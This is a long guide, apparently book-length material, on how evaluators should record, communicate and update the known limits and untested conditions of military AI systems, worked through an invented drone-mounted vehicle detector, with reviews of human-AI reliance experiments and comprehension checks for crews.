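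*MIL-DTL-87268D*, a US military specification for electronic technical manuals, requires each warning about a physical hazard to state the specific hazard, where it is, how to avoid it and what happens if the warning is ignored. The reader must not have to look anything up elsewhere. The specification doesn't require a numerical threshold or a sign that the hazard is present. Leaving these out may be fine for a hot pipe, which burns anyone who touches it, but a recogniser can get worse gradually as haze thickens, and Simpson's was equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

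### The fields of the record

Known failures are one of ten fields in a full handover record. Several others come from Mitchell and colleagues' model card, but it has no dedicated fields for assumptions about procedures, expiry, or what to do outside the tested conditions.

| Field | What to write |
| --- | --- |
| Version | The exact model, threshold, sensor and processor that the evaluator tested, and what has changed since the last version |
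| Intended task | What the system is for, which misuse is most likely, and why that misuse would fail |
| Tested conditions | Conditions that an operator can observe, with the number of separate flights, sites or days for each |
| Untested conditions | Conditions and combinations that the unit may meet but for which the evaluator has no results |
| Results by condition | Missed targets and false alarms in each condition, with counts and intervals |
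| Known failures | Each failure in five parts: condition, number, effect, sign, action |
| Assumptions about users and procedures | What the evaluator took for granted about training, workload, maintenance and checking |
| Outside the tested conditions | What operators should do, and who may authorise them to continue |
| Contact | Someone who can answer while the system is in use, and who collects reports of failures |
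| Expiry | A date, and the changes that make the record invalid sooner |

When operators are told not to use a model for a task, they should also be told why. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a one-page fact sheet for a hospital model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die during the stay. The sheet rules out using the model to decide who gets a bed in intensive care. The model learned from patients who received treatment, so a low predicted risk may only mean that hospitals usually treat such patients intensively. An earlier model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk for this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can also see why the model shouldn't be used to send people home.

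*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains how the developers discovered the problem. During a discussion of how staff would use the model, someone asked whether it could also help select patients for intensive care. The danger was not immediately clear even to the developers. An evaluator could ask future users directly what else they might be tempted to do with the model.

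Assumptions take little effort to write down, and operators can often check them faster than evaluators can. If the Patriot message had included the line "We assume that you restart every few hours", Alpha's crew could have seen at once that the assumption was false. The vehicle detector's evaluator might have assumed that crews clean the lens before each flight.

Known failures and untested conditions need separate fields, because crews and commanders should respond to them differently. The detector's recall in snow is about 40%, so a commander can decide whether that is enough for a particular mission. The detector hasn't been tested in rain, where its recall might be 10% or 90%. A cautious crew may do the same thing in both conditions today, but the detector needs to be improved for snow and tested in rain.

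An untested condition can also produce a failure that nobody imagined. In 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, six F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii to Japan for the first time, and their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation and much of their communications, and followed refuelling aircraft home in good weather. Nobody could have listed that crash as a known failure, but an entry such as "never flown across the Date Line" might have prompted someone to test the crossing in a simulator first.

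Some entries need a third label, between "measured" and "not tested". The Patriot's 20-hour limit, for example, was calculated from a measurement at 8 hours, so its label should be "calculated".

Developers tend to neglect limits. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the model cards it examined described intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Many of the experts said that people often fill in these sections too vaguely. One explained that developers without much clinical background find it hard to judge what is critical. Interviews with sixteen volunteers can't show how common the problem is, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests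 that evaluators and operators should write the limits together.

### One page for the drone crews

The ten fields won't fit on a page that a crew can use in flight, so crews need a short version. Sendak and colleagues designed one for clinicians, the Model Facts label, based on product information for food, drugs and medical devices. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, includes warnings not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or to use it in intensive care without further evaluation. Every new hospital needs its own label, with results from its own patients. Sendak and colleagues offered the design for discussion and said it still needed rigorous testing. Mingels and colleagues later showed participants three formats. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but they all saw the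 formats in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences.

The vehicle detector's page should also be tailored to each unit's local conditions. Of every 100 vehicles that the northern unit meets, the detector will miss about 24 in snow, 6 in haze and 2 in clear weather, so the unit's page starts with snow, which a desert unit's page might not mention. The example below uses the earlier test results and adds a few invented details, such as the visibility limit for haze.

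> **Vehicle detector 3.2, camera B, threshold 0.5: northern crews**
>
> This notice is valid until 1 June 2027, or until anyone changes the software, camera, processor or threshold. Use the detector to find places worth a closer look. A vehicle may be present even when there is no alarm. Check the image before you report an alarm, because even in clear weather only about 1 alarm in 12 is a real vehicle.

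| Conditions | What to expect | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow on the ground, by day or at twilight | **Tested, poor.** Finds 4 vehicles in 10. Only 1 alarm in 300 is real. Scores look normal. | Search the video by eye. Never report an area clear because there were no alarms. |
| Haze (visibility under 5 km) with the camera less than 45° below the horizontal | **Tested, poor.** Finds 4 vehicles in 10. Scores look normal. | Move until the camera points down by more than 45°. If you can't, search by eye. |
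| Haze with the camera more than 45° below the horizontal | **Tested, good.** Finds 9 vehicles in 10. | Use normally. |
| Clear weather | **Tested, good.** Finds 9 vehicles in 10. | Use normally. |
| Rain, snow at night, or reports of vehicles under nets | **Not tested.** | Search by eye, as if you had no detector. Save the video for the test team. |

> Treat any condition not listed here as not tested. The figures are for a clean lens. The test desk takes questions and reports of vehicles that the detector missed at extension 4417, day or night.

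The second row is probably the most valuable, because the crew can use it to raise recall from about 40% to 90% by changing the flight path.

A number belongs on the page if a different value would change what the crew does. The interval for recall in snow runs from 28% to 54%, or wider if images from the same flight resemble each other. Crews should search by eye if recall is anywhere in that range, so "4 in 10" is enough for them. The longer technical version includes the interval, the counts, the number of flights, the results at other thresholds and the full list of missing pairs. It also includes the assumption behind "1 alarm in 12", that one image in a thousand contains a vehicle. Mission planners and evaluators need all of this, and a crew should be able to look it up before a flight.

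American military manuals are arranged similarly. MIL-STD-38784A requires any technical manual that contains warnings to have a safety summary, which goes at the front of a printed manual. MIL-DTL-87268D also places each warning directly before the step it applies to.

Any short version leaves out something that could matter one day. Telling crews to treat unlisted conditions as untested makes omissions safer, because they won't assume that an unlisted condition is approved. But they may also stop using the detector in conditions where it works well. Listing everything has failed before. Haddon-Cave, a judge who had led the inquiry into a fatal Royal Air Force accident, criticised military safety documents in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He wrote that they were often long in order to justify the invoice, and that they gave minor hazards as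 much attention as catastrophic ones.

A short page can still include a rare failure if the consequences are bad enough. If the detector had marked even one ambulance as a military vehicle in testing, that error should go at the top of every unit's page, even if crews rarely see ambulances.

### Secrecy

An enemy who read the northern unit's page would know to move vehicles in snow. Governments are cautious about such information even when the results are good. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about measures that could reduce mistrust between states, such as crisis hotlines, incident sharing and cards that describe an AI system's uses and limits. It notes that states are reluctant to reveal military capabilities, and that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A state can give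 foreign governments a vague card without endangering its own crews, but vagueness in the page those crews use would put them at risk.

Evaluators can decide what to put on that page by comparing what an enemy would gain from knowing a limit with what the crew could do about it. The comparison is easy for the Patriot. To exploit the weakness, Iraq would have needed to know how long each battery had been running, while a crew could remove it in 90 seconds. An enemy also gains little from being told limits that are easy to guess, such as that cameras work less well in haze.

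A harder case would be a paint pattern that makes a lorry invisible to the detector. Knowing the pattern would be very valuable to an enemy, and crews could do little about it except search by eye. The evaluator might give crews only that instruction and keep the pattern in a classified technical version. But without the condition and the sign, crews can't tell when the instruction applies, so they have to follow it everywhere and lose much of the benefit of the detector. That loss may be acceptable for a few weeks while developers retrain the model. If the weakness is permanent, it would probably be better to classify the crews' page and include the pattern on it.

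Officials can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. A record that omits a limit for security reasons should therefore name, at least in the classified version, the person who decided to omit it, the commanders who know about the limit and the date of the next review.

### Warnings written for lawyers

Suppliers may have legal reasons to write too little or too much. A company may fear that describing a failure will serve as evidence that it knew. Or it may protect itself with a sentence like "Not for use in adverse weather; the user must verify all outputs." After an accident in haze, the company can point to that sentence. The crew can't do much with it, because it gives no number for "adverse". Verifying every output, including every image without an alarm, also means watching all the video, which is the work the buyer wanted the detector to reduce.

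*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting whole AI systems, mentions a "scope" field for model cards that excludes known issues the producer has no intention or ability to resolve. Users benefit from learning that a problem is permanent, but a supplier could use such a field to hide a bad result. If the vehicle detector's supplier declared snow out of scope, overall reported recall would rise from 89.2% to 91.8% (872 of 950 images), although the northern unit would still encounter 40% of its vehicles in snow.

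A buyer can prevent this by requiring a measured result, or the words "not tested", for every excluded condition that its units are likely to meet. The evaluator should write the final wording, because it has less to lose than the supplier from being candid. If the supplier employs the evaluator, they have the same incentives, so the buyer's own testers should at least review the wording. The evaluator can then show each warning to a crew and ask what they would do differently after reading it. If they would do nothing differently, the warning needs rewriting or belongs in a separate document with the supplier's legal terms.

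### Assurance cases

The argument that a system is good enough belongs in an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can also cover whether the system does its job. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, the main claim for any AI system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope".

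That condition means the claim can hold even when the system fails outside its defined scope. If the Patriot's scope had been a few hours at one site, the claim could have remained true on 25 February, because Alpha Battery was far outside that scope. Everyone who approved the argument would have been right, but the crew would have been no safer. The framework has developers document expected use and foreseeable misuse and plan how to keep stakeholders informed, but operators can stay within the scope only if they know what it is.

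An assurance case can also be wrong about conditions inside the scope. In 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's original manufacturers had spent four years on a safety case that declared it safe, although 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

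Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when done properly, but wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing them. In his speech, he also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They advised that, because systems normally enter service with limitations, a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed.

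Applied to the vehicle detector, this kind of argument exposes a weakness in the one-page example. Suppose the northern unit claims that its crews, with the detector and the page, will find at least 80% of vehicles. With the measured recall in clear weather and haze, and a share $x$ found in snow, the claim requires

$$0.3\times 94\%+0.3\times 80\%+0.4x\ge 80\%,$$

so crews who search by eye must find about 70% of the vehicles in snow. The evaluator measured the detector's recall in snow, but nobody has measured the crews'. The claim also assumes that a crew has time to watch all the video, which may be false on a busy flight. Until someone tests crews over snow, "search the video by eye" is a sensible precaution with no evidence behind it, and the record should list it under assumptions.

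## Getting the record to operators and checking that they use it

The northern unit's page helps only if crews receive it, read it and change how they fly. Armed forces already have several ways to send test limits to the people who use equipment. Researchers have tested whether such information changes what people do, including in some experiments with soldiers and officer cadets, and the results are mixed.

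### How limits already reach military users

The closest thing the US Army has to a handover record is the safety release, issued by the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC). ATEC's *Safety Verification*, an older web page, quotes the Army's definition of a release as a formal document that goes to any user or test organisation before troops train with, use or maintain a system. The release describes the specific hazards found in tests and analyses, along with operational limits and precautions. Before writing one, ATEC asks who will use the equipment, in what weather and terrain, and how they will be trained. In the past, ATEC's commander signed each release, which applied to one event at one time and place.

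ATEC has since loosened these rules. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, explains that more junior officials can now sign releases, and that a release can stay valid indefinitely as long as nobody changes the hardware or software. Each release now rates every hazard with and without precautions, so that a unit's commander can decide how much risk to accept. Anyone with an Army access card can search an online store of releases. During a recent series of exercises, ATEC's evaluators wrote more than 50 releases, mostly for small drones and counter-drone equipment.

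The new rules get equipment to units faster, but they could cause trouble for AI. If the northern unit's detector had a release with no expiry date, it could stay valid when the unit moved from clear autumn weather into snow, because the hardware and software would be the same. A safety release also deals mainly with harm to soldiers and equipment. ATEC's examples of hazards include electric shock, noise and moving parts, and a detector that misses six vehicles in ten over snow might not count as one. (It ought to, if an infantry column is relying on it.)

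A unit that keeps the equipment after a trial may not get a safety release, which is the document written for users. Under the rules on ATEC's older page, ATEC instead issues a safety confirmation, which gives its findings to the system's developer and supports the decision to field the system. The unit then depends on someone copying the limits into the manual.

Other documents can fill some of this gap. When the Army quickly equips a unit before testing is complete, its testers can send the unit a capabilities and limitations report. Aircraft have much more binding limits, such as a maximum speed. An airworthiness authority approves these limits, and crews find them in the flight manual. The British equivalent is the release to service. Tactics publications advise crews how to use a system against an enemy, and new-equipment training teaches them to operate it.

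| Channel | Who issues it | Who uses it | How far it binds the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety release | ATEC | The unit's commander and safety staff, and test organisations | The commander weighs the risks and sets the unit's rules |
| Capabilities and limitations report | The operational test agency | The unit that receives the equipment early | It informs decisions but is not an order |
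| Airworthiness limits or release to service | The airworthiness or release authority | Aircrew, mostly through the flight manual | Crews need permission to exceed a limit |
| Tactics publication | The service's tactics and doctrine staff | Crews and mission planners | Usually guidance, which crews apply with judgement |
| New-equipment training | The programme manager's trainers | Operators and maintainers | Depends on whether the unit requires crews to qualify |

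The vehicle detector's limits belong in more than one of these documents. "Never report an area clear because there were no alarms" should be a binding rule for flights over snow, because a tired crew will be tempted to break it. The advice to point the camera down more steeply in haze fits better in a tactics publication, since a steeper angle may take the drone closer to enemy fire. The full table of results could go in a capabilities and limitations report. Whoever maintains the record must keep all these versions consistent, so each should give the record's version number.

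### Blank fields and mistaken assumptions

If nobody writes down a model's limits, no channel can pass them on to operators. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections much less often. These cards are public, and many were written by people with no contract to satisfy, so they aren't evidence of what defence suppliers do.

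The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. That may encourage developers to write cards, but a download doesn't show that anyone read about the model's limits.

Other limits get lost because teams make false assumptions about each other's work. For example, a data scientist might assume that the drone will send sharp video, when the engineer who set up the radio link has compressed it heavily. Lewis and colleagues studied such mismatches among data scientists, software engineers and operations staff in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021). They collected examples by interviewing 20 practitioners and then checked them in a survey, according to *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners*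 (2023).

Lewis and colleagues planned to describe each part of a system in machine-readable form and to write each mismatch as a formal rule. The vehicle detector could have a rule that the camera on the drone must match the camera in the record. If someone fitted another camera, the screen would show "not tested" before take-off, even if nobody had opened the record. A rule like this might have detected the change of sensor in Simpson's account. It can't detect a condition that the software can't observe, such as nets over the vehicles, so crews still need to know the limits.

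### Experiments on describing a system's failures

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested a short on-screen warning at the moment of use. The researchers recruited 225 American crowd workers and gave each one 30 items from one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a warning on the 10 items where the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate, but they had prepared the answers themselves, and 73% were correct.

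People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. On the satellite images, people working alone were about 90% accurate, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference overall.

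The warnings were most useful for telling two kinds of woodpecker apart. On this task, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, because they trusted it when it was wrong. People who also saw the warning did about as well as those with no AI.

On the reviews, however, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they applied to. This is surprising because a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings didn't make it clear enough what to do. A drone crew could have the same difficulty with "finds 4 vehicles in 10" if the page didn't also tell them to search by eye.

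The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. An evaluator who measured crews' trust with a questionnaire could therefore miss a change in their behaviour.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used practice to teach people when to rely on an AI. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with an AI's help. Everyone first read a card much like a model card, which gave the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy in several conditions, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights. Some participants then had a series of lessons. In each, they judged an image, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of that kind of image with advice on whether to rely on the AI for it. They repeated any lesson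 they got wrong.

People who had only the card were 77.2% accurate with the AI's help, slightly worse than the AI alone at 79%. People who also had the lessons were 82.6% accurate and took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. This is the best evidence here that operators need more than a document, though each group had only 50 people and the result was barely statistically significant.

It is less clear why the lessons worked. Another group practised on images selected by a different method, without the written descriptions, and was 80.4% accurate. That was not significantly better than the card alone, nor clearly worse than the full lessons. Much of the gain may have come from practice with feedback, in which case a unit without the software to write the descriptions could still get much of the benefit.

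In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, and the lessons had no effect. The model was right 73% of the time and people alone 53%, so relying on the model was a good strategy and there was less to teach. On-screen advice about when to use the AI did not significantly help in either task. In the multiple-choice task, people who had only this advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

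In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers asked participants to describe the AI's weak areas in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but the result suggests that an evaluator should check that people understood a lesson, not just that they attended it.

Results from crowd workers judging birds may not apply to crews flying drones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies that measure how people rely on AI, criticises the field for depending on lay users. It also finds that about a third of the studies simulated the AI, as Cabrera and colleagues did. Simulating an AI lets researchers control its errors, but it may fail in ways that a real one wouldn't.

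### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Military experiments have mostly measured whether people rely on AI too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" in these conditions or as still being tested.

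People changed their answer about 1.7 percentage points more often when they believed the AI had been extensively tested, a small effect given that they changed their answers in about 23% of all rounds. The description mattered more to people who already trusted AI. Reliance also varied with people's knowledge of AI. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those who knew least, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Researchers did not assign people to these levels of knowledge, so the pattern may have other causes, but it is a reason to be careful with short, enthusiastic introductions to a new system.

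*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task with 236 West Point cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. For 702 civilians of similar age and education, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. So the cadets paid attention to whether someone had tested the system, and the civilians mostly didn't. Their training may explain this, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. (The paper's text and its tables disagree about how often each group switched, so the ratio is safer to use than the percentages.)

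However, the cadets' attention to testing couldn't have made them more accurate. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no better than the other. Operators who learn only that a system passed its tests could make a similar mistake and trust it more everywhere, including in conditions where it fails.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested military personnel on a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Its two experiments had 2,015 Israeli participants in total, according to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers,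 especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

This suggests that soldiers respond to information about an AI's output. But the outcome measured was their willingness to approve a strike, and a more willing soldier isn't necessarily more accurate. An analyst given details about one recommendation, rather than a test record, might also be persuaded that a particular alarm is sound without learning that most alarms over snow are false.

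A warning about errors can have the opposite problem. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels that looked like the output of an object recogniser, and some of those labels were wrong. In one set of films, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle, so correct labels could have improved their decisions considerably. But across the experiment, neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference.

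The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest that this may have led the cadets to ignore all the labels. They didn't test this explanation, which would have required a group without the warning. The cadets may also have preferred to trust their own eyes, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, a warning that "labels may be inaccurate" gives people no way to tell good labels from bad ones. A crew told only that the detector "can make mistakes" could reasonably ignore it in clear weather too, and lose the help of a system that finds 94% of the vehicles.

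The drone crews' worst problem is a detector that gives no alert when it should, and these experiments provide little evidence about it. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. The traffic-light task comes closest, because the AI sometimes reported no light when there was one. But its participants had to judge every image, while a crew may watch hours of video with nothing in it.

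### Choosing how to deliver each limit

None of these experiments compared a document, a briefing, practice and an on-screen warning on the same task, so evaluators have to choose among them partly by reasoning about what each can do.

Every unit should have a document, because it is inexpensive and crews can look things up in it. But it is also the easiest format to ignore. In the traffic-light experiment, people who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it.

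A briefing lets crews ask questions and lets the evaluator hear about conditions the test didn't cover. It should probably start with the model's limits. *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths, limitations and purpose at the outset, as well as the reasons for individual predictions. A briefer could start by telling a drone crew which vehicles the detector misses in snow, and explain the network's design only if asked.

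Practice is the method with the best evidence, but it takes the most time. The vehicle detector's evaluator already has suitable images, because the detector missed a vehicle in 30 snowy and 30 hazy test images. Crews could search these images for vehicles, see what the detector missed, and then read the matching row of their page. They should also practise on images where the detector works well, or they may come to think it always fails.

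An on-screen warning suits a condition that changes during a flight and that the crew can act on. The drone's software tracks the camera angle, so once the crew reports haze, it could show "Point the camera down more than 45°" whenever the angle is too shallow. A permanent warning about snow would be less useful to the northern unit, which encounters 40% of its vehicles in snow, because people start to ignore messages that appear continuously, as Cabrera and colleagues note. The snow warning must also not depend on an alarm, because the vehicles that matter most are those the model misses, and they don't trigger one.

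Some researchers are trying warnings that adapt to the user. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that displays a score for how trustworthy the machine is, an estimate of how much the user trusts it, and a warning that depends on the gap between them. Its test had 15 participants, five in each scenario, and a hidden researcher made some of the interventions. The test is far too small to justify giving such a display to a weapon crew.

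A sensible combination for the northern unit would be the page, a short briefing, an hour of practice and one on-screen warning about camera angle in haze. The evaluator then has to check whether the combination works.

### A comprehension check for the drone crews

The American manual already requires evaluators to assess whether users' instructions are good enough, and a comprehension check is one way to do that. The evaluator should test crew members who have received the usual page, briefing and practice, with no extra coaching. They can keep the page, since they would have it in flight, but they get only 20 seconds for each question. They answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options would give hints.

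| Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. There is snow on the ground in daylight, and no alarm for ten minutes. Do you report the area clear? | No. Search the video by eye first. |
| 2. Visibility is 3 km and the camera points 30° below the horizontal. What do you do? | Move until it points down by more than 45°. If that's impossible, search by eye. |
| 3. It starts to rain. What share of vehicles will the detector find? | Nobody knows. Search by eye and save the video. |
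| 4. Technicians fitted a different camera last night. Can you still use the page? | No. Treat the detector as untested and call the test desk. |
| 5. Visibility is 3 km and the camera points 60° below the horizontal. What do you do? | Use the detector normally. |
| 6. An alarm over snow has a high score. Can you rely on it? | No. Scores look normal there even when the detector is wrong. Check the image. |
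| 7. The detector raises an alarm in clear weather. Do you report a vehicle? | Only after checking the image, because about 11 alarms in 12 are false. |
| 8. You fly into blowing dust, which isn't on the page. What do you do? | Treat it as not tested and search by eye. |

Question 5 is meant to identify people who distrust the detector everywhere. Without it, someone could score well by answering "search by eye" to almost everything.

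A person passes by answering the first five questions correctly and making at most one mistake on the other three. Before the page goes to every northern crew, the evaluator could require 14 people out of 14 to pass. By the same calculation as for the ambulances, this would give 95% confidence that at least 80% of similar crew members would pass. To allow one failure, the evaluator would need 22 people. (The 80% is illustrative. For a system that fires weapons, it should be higher.)

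If several people fail the same question, the page or the training is probably at fault. The evaluator should revise it and repeat the check with new people, because the original group now knows the answers. Once the page has passed this check, each unit can ask every crew member the same questions before their first flight with the detector and retrain anyone who fails.

Crews can know the right answer and still not act on it, so the check also needs a practical part. The evaluator could run the detector on recorded video in a simulator and show crews the results, including long stretches with no vehicles. Some clips should contain vehicles that the detector missed over snow, and others should show clear weather, where it works well. The evaluator should keep these clips out of the practice sessions so that crews can't do well just by remembering them. If half the crews, chosen at random,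 do the exercise before they receive the page and training, and the rest do it afterward, the evaluator can see whether the page and training make a difference.

The exercise would also measure what share of the vehicles crews find in snow. The northern unit's assurance argument lacks this figure and relies on the claim that it is about 70%. If four trained crews each searched 15 snowy clips, with one vehicle in each, and found 50 of the 60 vehicles, the 95% interval would run from 72% to 91%, which would support the claim. If they found 45, the interval would start at 63% and the claim would remain in doubt. Both intervals should be wider, because the crews watch the same clips and some crews are better than others.

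Suppose instead that the crews answer question 1 correctly and then stop watching the video after half an hour without an alarm. Rewording the page won't fix that, but the unit could shorten the shifts, add a second person to watch the screen, or stop counting a flight over snow as a search.

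## Updating the record when the model, the sensor or the mission changes

A page describes the detector, the camera and the surroundings as they were during the test, so it can become wrong within months of passing its comprehension check. Four kinds of change can make it false. The examples below use the invented vehicle detector.

| What changes | Example | How it first shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
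| The model | The supplier retrains version 3.2, or compresses it to fit a smaller processor | The same stored image gets a different score |
| The sensor or data feed | Technicians fit a new camera, or the radio link compresses the video more heavily | Brightness, sharpness or the number of alarms jumps on the day of the work |
| The environment or the enemy | The enemy starts to put nets over its vehicles | Alarms become rarer, but patrols on the ground meet as many vehicles as before |
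| The task | A commander who used the detector to choose places for a closer look now uses it to count vehicles | Orders and reports change, for example to include vehicle counts that nobody has checked. The images and scores look the same |

Compression is easy to overlook, because a supplier may not think of the result as a new model. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, compressed several image classifiers by storing their parameters in 4 bits instead of 32. In their worst case, a classifier lost 5.6 points of accuracy on photographs with severely altered contrast (39.5% to 33.8%), but only about a point on ordinary photographs (79.9% to 78.9%). Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, compressed 26 models that count people in crowds and tested each on four sets of photographs. The 8-bit versions were more accurate than the originals in 41 of 104 comparisons on clean images,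 and their robustness to degraded images changed in no consistent direction. So someone has to rerun the test on the compressed model, including the difficult conditions, because an evaluator can't account for compression by subtracting a few points from the original result.

Hasan and Peng's results also suggest which sensor changes to worry about. Blurring the distant part of the scene roughly doubled the average counting error, while adding shadows raised it by only 12%. The comparison is rough because they had no common scale of severity for blur and shadow. Still, a slightly out-of-focus lens could matter more to a drone crew than a change in the light.

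### Retesting and reissuing the page

The Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to decide which changes will trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must also include a plan for monitoring the system, so that someone notices changes in its design or environment. The manual leaves the triggers themselves to the manager, who could write "significant changes" and comply. For the vehicle detector, more useful triggers would be:

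- anything that ends the page's validity, such as a software change or the expiry date
- a month in which more than 5% of the vehicles in a random sample of images appear in conditions marked "not tested"
- two confirmed reports of the same new kind of failure
- a new task in the unit's orders

The evaluator can tie the page to a version of the model by recording a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The drone's software can calculate the hash at start-up and show "not tested" if it doesn't match the recorded one.

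After a trigger, the evaluator first runs the detector on a fixed set of stored images, the regression set, and compares the results with earlier ones image by image. Suppose version 3.3 finds 20 of the 50 vehicles in the snowy images, as version 3.2 did, but only 12 of the 20 are the same vehicles. Recall is still 40%, but the new version misses eight vehicles that the old one found, and the crews need to know this if all eight are tanks.

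The evaluator should withhold the regression set from the supplier, like any independent test set. The set contains only conditions that someone thought of before the first test, so the evaluator also needs a new random sample from the field, including images with no alarm. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from the Pentagon's AI office, advises testers to save data for later because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

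The reissued page should mark what has changed, for example "Changed since 3.2: in haze, point the camera down by more than 50°, not 45°." Crews who know the old page may otherwise skim the new one. A new warning should go out at once even if a software fix will follow, since the fix may arrive too late, as the Patriot's did in 1991.

Withdrawing old copies takes some care. If a unit has updated four of its six drones, both pages are correct, each for its own drones, so the version number should appear on the page and on the screen. The unit can destroy the old page when it has updated the last drone, but the evaluator should keep a copy. The manual expects testers to support safeguards such as returning to an earlier version when a new one causes problems, and crews would then need the earlier page again. (Suppliers replace language models so often that an evaluator may struggle to finish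 this cycle at all.)

### Deciding whether a fall in recall is real

Suppose the evaluator checks a random sample of the northern unit's images and finds 40 that show a vehicle in snow. The detector found 10 of these vehicles (25%), compared with 20 of 50 (40%) in the test. If recall hasn't changed, the best estimate of it is 30 out of 90, or one-third, and the standard error of the difference between the two samples is

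$$\sqrt{\tfrac13\times\tfrac23\times\left(\tfrac1{50}+\tfrac1{40}\right)}=0.10 .$$

The difference of 15 points is therefore 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. If each flight supplied ten images, and those images resemble one another as much as in the earlier example, the probability of a chance difference this large rises from 13% to about 44%.

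This fall in recall isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but that doesn't show that recall has held steady. If we start with no opinion about either figure and treat the images as independent, the probability that recall fell is about 93%.

The result doesn't justify a new warning, because the page's existing advice that crews search snow by eye is as sound at 25% recall as at 40%. The evaluator should still add the result to the technical record and tell the mission planners, because the unit's overall recall would be 62% instead of 68% if the 25% figure is right.

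Clear weather would be different, because the page's guidance for it is "Use normally". If the detector found only 32 of 40 vehicles in clear images, after finding 752 of 800 in the test, the crews should hear about it the same day, because a result that poor would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

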